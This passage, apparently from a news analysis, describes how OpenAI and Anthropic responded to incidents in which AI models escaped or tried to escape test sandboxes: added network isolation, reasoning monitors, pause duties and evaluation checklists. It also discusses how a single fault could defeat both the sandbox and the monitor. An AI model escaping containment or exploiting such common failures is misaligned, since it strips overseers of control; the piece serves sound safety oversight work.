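OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now designs on the assumption that any workload, service or machine may be compromised, which is close to Preckshot's approach. High-risk workloads now have one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the wider computing cluster.

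OpenAI has extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but alerts had also reached staff in June and July, so the new duty to pause may matter more than the earlier warning.

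Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has added a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it runs. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices:

- Check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access.
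- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of describing what it supposedly can't do.
- Monitor the run and stop it if the model exceeds its limits.

An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

These practices would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but they test the safeguards one at a time and don't test whether one mistake could defeat both the sandbox and the monitor. OpenAI's plan calls for independent controls, but the reviews of the plan that OpenAI describes are by an internal safety group and a board committee. The four claims that Apollo Research agreed to check for OpenAI in November concern subversion by models, and none requires a test of whether two safeguards could fail from the same cause.

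An outside assessor could add that test to either arrangement. At OpenAI, the assessor could take control of a machine that manages the sandbox's network settings and check whether that machine can also change the cluster's network settings. At Anthropic, the assessor could give a model false information about its environment and record whether the model, the live monitor and the later review of the model's reasoning all fail to detect the error.
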